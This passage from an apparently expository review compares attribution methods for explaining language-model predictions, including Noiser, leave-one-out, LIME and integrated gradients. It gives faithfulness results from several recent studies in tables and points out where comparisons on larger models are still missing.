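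In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) used the uncorrected metrics to compare ten methods on six newer models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their own method, also called Noiser, adds a little random noise to one token's embedding at a time and measures how far the target's probability falls. The noise is just weak enough that the prediction stays the same whichever token receives it. On Vafa and colleagues' analogies, Noiser averaged 5.07 and leave-one-out came second with 3.01. These averages need some caution because eight of the nine older methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, which is probably a copying error. Noiser also came first on each of the other four models.

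Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to sufficiency. They took factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" and gave the highest-scoring half of the words to a separate judge, Llama 3.3 70B, which had to supply the missing word. These are the average success rates:

| Method | Judge finds the word |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51% |
| Noiser | 45% |
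| LIME (a linear fit to randomly altered inputs) | 39% |
| Gradient times embedding | 31% |
| Attention, last layer | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 20% |
| Attention rollout | 16% |

Leave-one-out also needed the fewest words when they removed the lowest-scoring words one at a time until the judge failed. So a simple erasure score, of the kind missing from the 2021 comparison, was the best of ten methods at finding words that are enough for the judge to recover the answer. However, the judge, a 70-billion-parameter model, may recover "basketball" from words that would not lead the smaller model to the same prediction, or fail where the smaller model would succeed.

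### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid both gaps and noise by replacing the important words with natural text. They train an editor, a language model that fills in masked words so that the text fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they mask the 10% of a text's tokens that the method ranks highest and ask the editor to fill the gaps so as to change the label. If the model being explained still predicts the original label, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. They count the method that needs the least masking to change the label as the most faithful.

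They applied this to their fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, using 200 texts from each dataset. The table shows the average share of tokens masked when they used the smallest of their three editors. Lower is better, and texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Method | Fine-tuned, review sentences | Fine-tuned, full reviews | Instruction-tuned, review sentences | Instruction-tuned, full reviews |
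|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norms | **33.5%** | **29.1%** | 41.4% | 42.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 32.7% | **40.8%** | 43.1% |
| Gradient times embedding | 40.5% | 36.1% | 42.9% | **41.2%** |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 44.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Random order | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

The simple methods did best. For the fine-tuned model, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were no better than a random order. This result may understate how well integrated gradients can do, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated its integral with only five steps, while Vafa and colleagues used 50 to 100. For the instruction-tuned model, all the methods were close to a random order, and on news articles none of them consistently beat it.

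The three editors ranked the attribution methods in largely the same way. For the instruction-tuned model, erasing words, masking them and replacing them with special tokens gave rankings that differed much more from one another, so the results of a comparison that uses only one of these may depend on which one it uses.

This test measures how few words it takes to change a prediction. A smallest sufficient subset can fail it when the context repeats the evidence, as {A} would in the either-word model. A fair comparison would need both this kind of test and one that keeps the rationale and rewrites everything else.

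### Missing comparisons on larger models

Of these newer comparisons, only Zhao and Shan's test on the small GPT-2 includes greedy rationalization, and none includes any other search for the smallest sufficient subset. Walker and Ewetz's tests of five scoring methods include neither. Other recent work uses larger units of text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) looks for the prompt sentences that most influence chosen sentences of the output.

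Alfageeh and colleagues searched for sufficient subsets on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they didn't compare delta debugging with attribution scores. No one appears to have compared greedy rationalization with attribution scores on a model larger than the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Vafa and colleagues used in 2021.
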